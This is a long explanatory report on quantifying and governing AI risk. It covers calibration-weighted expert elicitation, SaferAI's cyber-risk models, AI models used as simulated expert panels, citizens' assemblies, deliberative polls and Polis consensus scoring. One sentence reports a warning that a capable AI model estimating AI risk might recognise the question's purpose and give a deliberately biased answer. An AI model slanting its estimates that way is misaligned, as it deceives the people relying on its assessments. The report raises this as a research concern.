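Experts on the same panel can differ greatly in calibration. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed 33 studies with panels of 4 to 21 experts. In a typical panel, the best expert's calibration score was about 890,000 times the worst expert's. In a separate paper on these studies, they report that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

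### Do performance weights work better?

In 32 of the 33 studies, performance weights gave a better overall score than equal weights. But this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours performance weights. The statistician Robert Clemen raised this objection and proposed leaving out one question at a time, setting the weights on the others and predicting the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later did the same for larger sets of studies and found an advantage for performance weights in the first set but no significant difference in the second.

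Cooke replied that leaving out one question is unfair to performance weights. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just when the combination has to predict that answer. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights on 80% of the test questions and scored the combination on the rest, repeating this for every possible split (45 splits for ten questions). Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues added newer ones.

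In that larger set, equal weights were better calibrated on the unseen questions, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights still scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower, and the measure of success, like the weights themselves, is based on calibration multiplied by information. Someone planning a factory's output might accept worse calibration in return for narrower ranges, but a ministry worried about a rare disaster might prefer wider ranges that are less likely to exclude it.

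Cooke originated the method and co-wrote both analyses, so independent replication would be valuable. There is good evidence, though, that some experts really are better at estimating than others. When Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, the differences between experts were smaller than in the real panels, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the best scores.

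### Test questions for harms that have never happened

Nobody can write a test question about the true frequency of AI-caused catastrophes, so researchers can only test experts on related matters. For a study of AI-assisted cyberattacks, they could ask about ransomware payments next quarter, the results of an unpublished trial in which novices attack a practice network with and without AI, or the share of hospital staff who click on a simulated phishing email. For biological risks, they could ask about the results of laboratory trials like the one described earlier.

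Such questions can show which experts give sensible ranges and which know the current facts, but not which understand the part of the problem that has no precedent. An expert may predict phishing rates very well and have no idea whether a criminal group would want to disable a hospital network. The results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suggest that these questions may also do little to settle disagreements about long-term risk.

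The calibration score also treats the test questions as independent, which is a problem if their answers have a common cause. For example, the answers to 20 questions about AI systems' scores next year all depend on how fast AI improves, so a well-calibrated expert may miss most of them if progress is unexpectedly fast. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, one on political violence, one on terrorism and conflict, and one on oil markets and growth, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 test questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

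It is hard to make up for this by asking more questions, because each takes time. Williams and colleagues cite a view that the method probably needs more than ten questions to work well, and a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The studies that Colson and Cooke analysed had between 7 and 17 test questions.

A reasonable compromise is to divide a scenario into steps and use test questions to weight experts only where the questions resemble the step. Researchers could use performance weights for the chance that a phishing email succeeds, and equal weights for the chance that criminals target hospitals. They should publish the spread of estimates for both, so readers can see which parts rest on tested judgement.

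### Expert estimates in models of cyber risk

Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, and their collaborators have divided cyberattacks into steps in this way. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes their first attempt, a two-hour online workshop. The workshop covered a single step, in which a criminal group that has already tricked an employee of a large company tries to develop and install malware. The researchers told the experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. They then presented five puzzles from the Cybench test in order of difficulty. For each one, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest puzzle its AI model could solve.

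The researchers invited 20 experts, and seven completed all the questions. The researchers later excluded two of the seven for misunderstanding the task. Following the IDEA protocol, the experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle: seven and a half to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. On average, they thought the models available at the time raised the chance of success to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

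The individual estimates, which the researchers published, show how discussion affected the results. For the fourth puzzle, five usable estimates remained:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| **Group B** | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Within each group, the estimates moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a capable model would help them greatly. Group B thought that solving isolated puzzles reveals little about real attacks, which involve many connected problems. The overall mean was 48%, although nobody's final estimate was between 33% and 55%. A researcher who ran only one group would have reported close agreement on either 58% or 33%.

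Murray and colleagues concluded that the largest uncertainty may be about what test results mean for real attacks rather than about the results themselves. They suggest trials that compare attackers with and without AI, because more puzzles of the same kind would not settle that question. Some participants felt drawn to raise their estimate for each new puzzle because the puzzles became steadily harder. Researchers could check for this by giving some experts the puzzles in random order.

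The same team then built complete models of nine kinds of attack, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. As Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, explain, each model multiplies four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

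Splitting an estimate into factors that are multiplied together shows which assumption matters, but it also multiplies disagreement. If one expert's figure for each of four factors is twice another's, their estimates of the damage differ by a factor of 16.

The researchers first used past incidents to estimate what each factor would be without AI, then had a specialist review the figures. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, reports a test of whether reviewers check such numbers. The team secretly falsified three of 12 probabilities and the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but only one reviewer took the test.

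To estimate the effect of AI, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They studied one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability, giving 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. Superforecasters led an online discussion between the rounds. According to the companion paper, a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

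To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly chose one of the nine experts at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's distributions and multiplied the values. The result is a linear pool with equal weights. Drawing all the values in each round from the same expert preserves the links between that expert's estimates. For example, an expert who expects AI to attract many amateurs may also expect less damage per attack.

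The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers, and their estimates of these quantities differed more as the AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without AI, perhaps because they had overlooked the no-AI figure. Another gave the same answer at every level of capability. The mean estimate of total damage was above the middle half of the distribution, so a few very high values largely determined it, and a median would have been considerably lower.

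In the models, the best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. But human experts estimated AI's effect for only one scenario, and AI models playing the part of experts did so for the rest. The models also assumed that attackers had full access to AI and that defenders did not respond with new measures. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement between several such models on which safeguards help most could be useful even if their estimates of damage differ widely.

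### AI models as simulated experts

Researchers simulate experts because human experts are scarce, expensive and slow. For its cyber risk models, the SaferAI team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make estimates as five experts with different professional profiles. In the scenario that human experts also assessed, the simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times higher.

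Simulated experts also produced some results that make little sense. They sometimes estimated that an AI model would help attackers less if it could solve a harder task in addition to all the easier ones. In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, their answers implied that AI had reduced the expected damage. This was partly because their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the original ones, which removed some of the rare but very costly outcomes from the average.

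In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea more thoroughly, using panels of five AI-simulated experts, including a malware specialist, a threat analyst and a compliance officer. The panels went through the usual Delphi rounds, and another AI model summarised the answers. Because the procedure is cheap, researchers can rerun it with new evidence or a clearer question.

To check accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz withheld a known result from one of three cybersecurity benchmarks and asked the panel to predict it from the other results. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both much weaker than the best models of late 2026, predictions correlated with true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other results.

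These correlations are weaker evidence about risk estimates than about benchmark predictions. When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. Most of the improvement over those results came from telling the panel which AI system it was assessing. Knowing that a new model is generally stronger than an old one helps a great deal in predicting its score, but much less in predicting how many criminals will use it. The benchmark test also used only one round of estimates, so it does not show that the discussion stage improves accuracy.

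Comparisons with human panels gave mixed results. On the malware question from the SaferAI workshop, GPT-5.1's panel differed from Group A by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The panel therefore disagreed substantially with Group B, and nobody knows which group was right. The panel running on Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates, which differed from Group A's by an average of 12.8 points. Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, both panels had a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120.

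A greater concern is that panellists running on the same model share its errors. Before any discussion, estimates from different profiles on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points, while estimates from the same profile on different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the gap between profiles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. Replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecaster profiles changed the estimates by only two or three points on average, so giving a model a different profile adds little new information.

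Averaging estimates helps less when their errors are correlated. Under a standard formula, if *n* estimates are equally reliable and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.9, averaging the estimates of five panellists is as good as averaging about 1.1 independent ones, and averaging those of 100 panellists is hardly better. Human experts share errors too, but they have at least had different careers and may have seen different evidence.

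Lorenz and Fritz found a shared error in the ransomware study. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay the ransom and that the average payment is $550,000. When asked about the ransom amount, four of the five panellists in each panel started from the product of the two figures, $165,000, instead of $550,000. The same misreading appeared in models from two different companies. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability.

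Agreement among simulated panellists at the end of a study is therefore a poor measure of certainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking instead at the spread of answers in the first round and at differences between underlying models. Even those differences can understate the uncertainty, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

Jackson and colleagues warn that when AI models estimate AI risk, they are closely related to the systems under assessment, and a more capable model might recognise the purpose of a question and give a biased answer. Policymakers may also be less willing to accept a risk estimate from an AI model than from a panel of named specialists. For the hospital study, the ministry could use simulated panels to find ambiguous questions and identify the factors that most affect the result, then spend its limited budget on human experts for those factors.

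## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls on AI

Experts can estimate how often AI agents will order the wrong medicine, but their expertise does not entitle them to decide how many errors patients should accept in return for faster treatment. Organisers of citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls put such questions to ordinary residents.

### From the question to the recommendations

A health ministry that wants an assembly's advice on AI agents that order medicines first has to write a question. If it asks "Which safeguards should hospitals put on these agents?", it assumes that hospitals will use them. "Should hospitals use AI?" is too broad to produce useful advice. If the ministry asks "Under what conditions, if any, should hospitals let AI agents order medicines?", members can reject the idea or propose conditions that the ministry could act on.

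According to Kyi and colleagues, the organisers then usually invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random and fill the seats by lottery from those who accept. They exclude politicians and anyone with a personal or professional stake, such as employees of the company that sells the agents. Pay, childcare and travel money help people who could not otherwise afford to attend.

Members then spend between a day and several months learning about the subject. The ministry's assembly might hear from a pharmacist who thinks the agents prevent errors and another who thinks they cause them. Chwalisz, writing for the OECD, warns that the public will not see the process as fair if members receive government brochures that argue for a particular solution. Members should also be able to ask for more information, for example from someone who can explain what happens if the software company goes bankrupt.

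Neutral facilitators lead the discussions, often in small groups. Organisers seat people with different backgrounds and attitudes at each table. Members exchange experiences and arguments before organisers tell them they will have to reach a decision, which may discourage them from taking sides too early. Some groups eventually want to talk without supervision. A facilitator quoted in The Conversation's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* recalls that every citizens' jury threw the facilitators out and later asked them back.

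Finally, members draft recommendations and vote on them. Many assemblies submit only those that more than 75% of members support. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which three-quarters of proposed policies had the support of over 90% of members. Such agreement may reflect real common ground, vague wording or a wish to finish on good terms. The Conversation suggests that pressure to agree hampered France's climate convention, and recommends separate majority and minority reports. The ministry would learn more if 70% of members voted for human approval of every order and the other 30% gave their reasons than if members unanimously called for "responsible use".

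Researchers know little about how assemblies turn hundreds of remarks into a few recommendations. In *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025) used language models to trace suggestions and each member's changing views through the transcripts of one in-person assembly. With such a record, a reader could check whether a popular idea disappeared because members rejected it or because nobody wrote it down.

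### The balanced lottery

If everyone accepted their invitation, a simple lottery would give each resident an equal chance of selection and, on average, produce a representative mix of people. But older and more highly educated people accept more often. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) explains that organisers therefore set a minimum and maximum number of seats for each group and hold the final lottery within those limits.

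Suppose 100 people volunteer for 20 seats, and 70 of them are graduates, compared with half of the country's adults. A balanced panel needs ten graduates and ten others, so each graduate has a 14% chance of a seat (10 of 70) and each of the others a 33% chance (10 of 30). The quota makes the panel look more like the population by giving volunteers unequal chances. It also gives graduates a reason to lie, since one who hid a degree would have a 32% chance (10 of 31).

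Real panels have several quotas at once. If *l*(*g*) and *u*(*g*) are the lower and upper limits for group *g*, a panel is acceptable if, for every group,

*l*(*g*) ≤ number of members from *g* ≤ *u*(*g*).

One person may count towards the quotas for women, people under 30 and residents of the north at once, so organisers cannot fill each quota separately. For large pools with many quotas, even checking whether any panel meets them all can be computationally hard.

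Selection software assigns a probability to each of many panels that meet the quotas, then draws one. A volunteer's chance of a seat is the total probability of the panels that include them. The software sets the probabilities to make these chances as equal as the quotas allow, which is fairer and limits what people can gain by lying. Organisers used one free tool, Panelot, to draw 1,071 panels in 2024 and 2025.

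A lottery can give everyone an equal chance of selection and still prevent some people from ever serving together. Suppose two women, A and B, and two men, C and D, are candidates for two seats, one for each sex. A coin toss between the panels AC and BD gives everyone a 50% chance, but A can never serve with D. Drawing from all four possible panels with equal probability also gives everyone a 50% chance, and either woman can serve with either man. Flanigan and Volić describe newer methods that spread the probability over more panels in this way. Other methods produce a public list of equally likely panels, so anyone can watch the organisers draw one.

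### What quotas miss

The Conversation cites a 2017 study in which 15% of people accepted their invitations on average. The rate was as low as 4% for larger, more demanding assemblies and reached 30% in a couple of exceptional cases. Most people who are invited therefore do not take part, and quotas correct only for differences that the organisers measure.

An invented example shows how large the remaining bias can be. Suppose organisers invite 1,000 people, 200 of whom are very interested in AI. If 20% of these 200 accept and 7.5% of the other 800 do, the pool contains 40 very interested people and 60 others, so the very interested make up 40% of the pool but only 20% of those invited. Balancing the panel on age and region will leave their share at about 40% if they are equally common in the pool across ages and regions. The same problem arises if people who distrust the government ignore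 its invitations.

Personality can also affect who takes part. In *Representative Personalities*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024) studied an Austrian citizens' assembly and found that participants recruited with the standard invitation were unrepresentative in their locus of control, the extent to which people believe they determine what happens to them. People who differ in this belief may reach different conclusions about regulation, and organisers can't use census data to correct the imbalance because censuses don't measure locus of control.

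Organisers can also set quotas for attitudes. Kyi and colleagues suggest this for assemblies on data protection, where people who care a lot about privacy might otherwise have too few seats or too many. For the hospital assembly, the ministry could ask volunteers how much they trust AI and compare their answers with a national survey. But the survey may also have missed people who distrust official requests.

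Every additional quota makes the others harder to meet. To fill its 110 seats, Climate Assembly UK sent 30,000 letters, a fifth of them to the postcodes with the lowest incomes. Two sexes, four age bands, five regions and three levels of education would make 120 combinations, more than there were seats. A panel can have the right shares of women and farmers but include no women who farm.

Some groups may need more seats than their share of the population. If 2% of residents have a serious chronic illness, a proportional panel of 100 has two members who can say what it is like to depend on a hospital's medicine orders. The Conversation argues for giving disadvantaged groups extra seats so that others hear them and take them seriously. Extra seats would help the assembly notice more considerations but make its vote a poorer estimate of what the whole public would decide.

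### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider an issue. Participants answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question competing experts, and then answer a second survey. A control group answers both surveys without deliberating.

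Many deliberative polls now take place online. Democracy.community describes groups of ten on a platform that limits each contribution to 45 seconds, encourages quiet participants to speak and can intervene when people are uncivil. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether such automated moderation can produce some of the same effects as meeting face to face. If it can, much larger polls would be affordable.

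The control group helps researchers separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of outside events. In this invented example, participants and controls say whether a person should approve every medicine order that an AI agent places.

| Support for human approval (invented figures) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| **Control group** | 50% | 53% | +3 points |

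The estimated effect of deliberation is the difference between the two changes:

(62 − 50) − (53 − 50) = 9 points.

The controls' three-point rise might come from news of a hospital error, which participants will have seen too. The calculation assumes that, without deliberation, participants' opinions would have changed as much as the controls' did. This is most plausible if the organisers assign people to the two groups at random. If participants are instead those who agreed to give up a weekend, they may follow the news more closely than the controls and respond to it more strongly.

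The estimate's margin of error depends on how many people changed their minds in each direction. Suppose 20% of participants moved towards human approval and 8% moved away, while 10% of controls moved towards it and 7% moved away. The estimated effect of deliberation would be a nine-point rise in support. With 202 participants and 273 controls, the 95% margin would also be about nine points, so the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to 18 points. With 52 participants and 67 controls, the margin would be about 17 points, and the poll could not show whether deliberation had raised or lowered support.

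The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's October 2025 poll on Colorado's consumer AI law had a national group and a Colorado group. The Colorado group was so small that only a large shift in its opinions could be distinguished from chance. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, as well as consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that develop or use the systems. The law covers algorithms that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a flat, so the results are weak evidence of what Americans would want for chatbots or the most advanced general-purpose models.

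A control group cannot show whether the briefing, the experts or the discussion changed participants' minds. Organisers could help separate these effects by adding a group that only reads the briefing. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, also stress that the result is hypothetical. If 62% of participants support human approval, that estimates what an informed public would think, while support among the actual public remains at 53%. A minister who acts on the first figure still has to persuade voters who did not take part.

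### Polls with company partners

In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 503 people in the United States and India how AI agents should behave. Its partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to these uses if agents had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. They also preferred agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of assuming them.

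The summary gives no percentages and mentions no control group, so it does not show how many people changed their minds or whether discussion was the reason. Designers can still learn from the findings that a request for approval may make some people willing to use an agent they would otherwise avoid, but the findings are not evidence that this safeguard would make a medical agent safe.

Meta had worked with the Stanford lab on similar events, called Community Forums, for several years. A 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality involved nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. The next one, on AI chatbots, had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Navigating the Future of AI*). *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, April 2024) gives the full results. The lab's *AI Wearables* covers a forum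 in which 300 Americans and 250 Indians considered privacy and wearable AI devices. The forums showed that such polls can work across languages and countries. Their results on chatbots are now mainly of historical interest, because participants were judging systems that talk with users, and by 2025 the lab was asking about agents that act for users.

### Combining experts and citizens

The Odyssean Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, has tried to combine expert foresight with public deliberation. In February 2026, experts on AI risk took part in foresight exercises to map possible outcomes and the main uncertainties. A National Citizens' Assembly on AI in the United Kingdom, due to conclude in November 2026, was then to deliberate on the findings.

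This order makes good use of what each group knows, but the experts may decide too much. If their map covers cyberattacks and pandemics but omits what happens to people who lose their jobs, members may spend their time choosing between the experts' concerns. A commenter in an online discussion of *The Odyssean Process* worried that whoever controls the expert stage could neutralise the democratic one. The reply was that the public would deliberate alone first, so that the experts' work did not influence members too early. The organisers could test this by publishing members' initial concerns next to their final recommendations. If every concern missing from the experts' map had disappeared, the worry would be justified.

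### The case for a global assembly

Some advocates want citizens to deliberate on AI across borders. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) place the idea in a long tradition that includes Swiss open-air assemblies and Indian village councils in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. Patel and Wilson (2025) report in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, initially to discuss climate change. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign for local assemblies and global deliberation to feed into international talks on AI.

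*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, August 2026) proposes a three-stage plan, because a full global assembly might take too long. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft statement of what AI should and should never do. People would then discuss the draft with one another online and revise it. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their results to a global assembly, which could approve, change or replace the draft.

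Landemore admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. Chatbot users do not represent humanity, the companies would control the models that summarise the answers, and those models' values may be more extreme than those of the people consulted. Landemore replies that the men who wrote early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected this instead of discarding the constitutions. The comparison supports a provisional draft only if the later stages take place. If money or interest ran out after the first stage, the companies' summary would be the only text.

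A month later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026, co-written with Tang) argued that an assembly could help rival companies and governments slow down together. The essay compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter chases a hare only out of fear that the others will do so first.

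Suppose, for illustration, that a country gains 4 if it and its rival both slow down, 0 if it slows down alone, and 3 if it races, whatever its rival does. If it thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it should slow down only if 4*p* is more than 3,, which means *p* must be above 75%. Anything that makes the rival's promise more believable can therefore persuade the country to slow down without a world government forcing it to. But if racing ahead of a rival that had slowed down were worth 5, the country would race even if it trusted the rival completely. The argument therefore depends on governments believing that a shared slowdown is worth more to them than a lead. A government that doubts the danger, or expects a lasting military advantage, may not believe this.

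Landemore and Tang say that trust requires verification and a witness all sides believe. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access similar to employees'. Landemore and Tang object that evaluators who work for the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. A global assembly, independent of companies and states, could be more credible.

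However, its members could not inspect a data centre themselves, so they would depend on technical inspectors, whom both sides would also have to trust. Membership could also be contentious. If seats were allocated in proportion to population, a 100-member assembly would have about 17 members each from China and India and only four from the United States. The US government might not accept the assembly's verdict, and members from authoritarian countries might fear punishment if they contradicted their governments.

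### Whether citizens are competent to judge

Members of an assembly on frontier AI would have to understand technical claims on which specialists disagree. Xiyue responds to this difficulty by separating four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to two of them: saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to the third, diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes secrecy. The fourth is responding to an emergency, when officials must act quickly, but an assembly can decide beforehand what they may do.

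For example, the hospital assembly could decide in advance that managers may switch off an AI agent without waiting for approval, but may not hide the reason from patients. Engineers would work out why the agent failed, and a later assembly could judge whether the managers followed the rules.

Kyi and colleagues cite research in which mini-publics deliberated well, overcame polarisation and were hard for elites to manipulate through framing. This research is a good answer to the claim that ordinary people cannot handle complex subjects, but deciding the pace of frontier AI also requires technical estimates. An assembly might recommend that developers pause if the yearly chance of a catastrophe exceeds one in 10,000. Experts would still have to estimate that chance, and the estimates in the surveys described earlier differ by far more than a factor of ten.

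### Who controls the agenda

Organisers choose the question, the briefing and the speakers, so they can influence the outcome without telling anyone how to vote. In a deliberative poll they also write the answer options. If participants can choose only among three privacy settings for an AI agent, the poll cannot show whether most of them would prefer that the company not release the agent.

The risk is greater when the organiser has a commercial interest. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* promised that the forum on AI agents would improve "product market fit" for companies and build legitimacy with users. Neither aim is improper, but organisers who want to learn what people would buy may never ask which uses of AI they would prohibit. A speaker quoted in DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*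 asked whether deliberation can ever be real oversight when it is commissioned by the organisations it is meant to govern. The speaker answered that such experiments are building blocks for democratic governance, not its final form.

Outside review is only a partial remedy, because reviewers who correct a briefing may have no power to change the question under discussion. For the forum on agents, non-profit organisations and academics checked the briefing material for balance and accuracy, and some of them answered participants' questions. In East Belgium, citizens also help to set the agenda for public deliberation, through a permanent council that Flanigan and Volić describe as the first in the world. A similar council for AI could choose which of a company's or ministry's plans should go to an assembly, including plans that the organisation would prefer not to discuss.

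### Advice without power

Governments and companies can usually ignore an assembly's recommendations. The Odyssean Institute's *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* argues that many advocates treat democratic governance as a cure-all without clear mechanisms or authority. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's 2023 programme on public input, reports that the programme funded ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants but led to nothing close to what the company's reach would allow.

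In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2022) opposes the general demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, arguing that it rests on weak grounds. Himmelreich also doubts the value of adding another layer of bureaucracy. Elected legislatures can already regulate hospital software, for example, and an assembly takes money and time that a regulator could spend on inspections.

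Defenders can reply that elections reveal little about voters' views on any single issue. Someone who votes for a party because of its tax policy has not told it how many medication errors are acceptable. An assembly can supply that information while leaving the legislature in charge, but the reply is convincing only if the legislature listens. If a ministry has already signed the contract for its AI agents, the assembly adds costs and makes it look as if the public consented, as one would expect from Himmelreich's objection.

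Making an assembly's recommendations binding would give them power, but people who were not selected could not vote the members out. Under intermediate arrangements, a parliamentary committee may review the recommendations, as in Ireland, and a government may have to explain why it rejects any of them. When an Irish assembly recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, voters made the final decision in a national referendum in 2018.

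A global assembly on AI would have no parliament or worldwide electorate to adopt its proposals. Landemore argues that its text could work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. States that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research or favourable arrangements for computer chips. Concern for reputation may be enough to shape norms over decades, but a decision on whether to train the next model may have to be made within weeks. Companies or governments would need to commit in advance to act on the assembly's answer for it to affect that decision.

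## Large online consultations

Online consultations can reach thousands of people within weeks, but each person may spend only a few minutes taking part, whereas a citizens' assembly can give a hundred people several days to think about AI. Organisers of online consultations also need a way to find what thousands of short contributions have in common, and they have to decide what counts as agreement.

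### How Polis works

Suppose the health ministry uses Polis, the open-source software, to consult the public on AI agents that order medicines. The ministry posts a question and a few "seed" statements, so the first visitors have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add short statements of their own but cannot reply to one another.

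Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe what the software does with the votes:

1. **It builds a matrix.** Each row is a participant and each column is a statement, with +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven.
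2. **It draws a map.** A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the directions in which votes differ most and turns each row into a point in two dimensions. People who vote alike end up close together.
3. **It finds groups.** The software tries dividing the points into two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that separates them most clearly.
4. **It ranks the statements** by how much agreement each one has across the groups.

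Polis shows statements in a partly random order, favouring those that are new, that already have support or that help to place people on the map. All else equal, a statement with no votes gets 81 times the weight of one with hundreds. This gives late ideas a chance, but the people who vote on a statement are those who happened to be online at the right time or who voted on many statements, so they are not a random sample of the participants.

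Taiwan's government used the software Polis to consult the public on issues such as how to regulate Uber. Small and colleagues describe this as the most consequential government use of Polis up to then.

### Scoring agreement across groups

The ranking uses a measure called group-informed consensus. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, part of the software's documentation, explains that Polis estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree with a statement, then multiplies the estimates:

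score = the product over all groups of (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2).

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half if nobody in the group has voted. Votes include passes, so passing lowers the score as much as disagreeing does. In this invented example, people in group A mostly trust the AI agents and people in group B mostly do not.

| Statement | Group A | Group B | Overall agreement | Score |
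|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents may renew routine prescriptions without approval | 40 of 50 agree | 10 of 20 agree | 71% | 41/52 × 11/22 = 0.39 |
| A pharmacist must be able to stop any order | 33 of 50 agree | 14 of 20 agree | 67% | 34/52 × 15/22 = 0.45 |

The second statement ranks higher even though fewer people agree with it, because it gets more agreement in the group that is less inclined to agree. Even a small group can block a statement. If all 100 members of one group agree and all ten members of another disagree, overall agreement is 91% but the score is only 0.08.

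The score can mislead readers who don't look at the votes behind it. If only three people in each of two groups have seen a statement, and all six agree with it, it scores 0.64, higher than both statements in the table. Scores from different consultations are also not comparable. With 80% agreement in every group, a statement scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five.

Multiplying the groups' levels of agreement can also favour the smaller group. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with groups of 70 and 30 people, in which 60 of the 100 support a statement. If 60% of each group agree, the product is 0.36. If 30 people in each group agree, it rises to 0.43, although most of the larger group did not support the statement. Remesh, another consultation platform, uses the lowest level of agreement in any group, so the statement would score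 higher in the first case. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), which uses this rule, acknowledges that it ignores group size and calls the choice of measure an open question whose answer may depend on the situation.

Blair and colleagues object more strongly to using a single division into groups. People who agree about AI agents may disagree about hospital budgets or whether to trust software companies, and sorting them into two to five groups on a flat map can hide those differences. Their alternative divides participants by their votes on each of the other statements in turn. To score the pharmacist statement, it checks how well the statement does among people who trust software companies and people who don't, then among people who want higher health spending and people who don't, and averages the results across all such divisions. In tests on votes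 from French presidential elections and from Polis, their measures changed much less than the Polis score when votes were missing. This is a considerable advantage because most participants vote on only a fraction of the statements.

### Three consultations on AI

The Collective Intelligence Project uses the term "alignment assembly" for a process that connects public input to decisions about AI. Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes one that the organization ran over two weeks in June 2023. The organization recruited 1,000 Americans who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, and asked what they wanted to ensure so that AI is safe for the public. Participants used AllOurIdeas, a tool that shows people two statements at a time, asks which they prefer, and ranks the statements by how often they win.

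The top statement was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, and that relying too much on something they don't understand is a "huge concern". A call for sufficient regulation ranked second. A proposal to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild" ranked last of 136, and the project concluded that people "categorically reject" a Wild West approach. But that proposal was so extreme that its low rank is little evidence about support for lighter regulation. Choosing between pairs of statements also shows only which one people prefer, so most people could in principle oppose even the top statement, only slightly less than the others.

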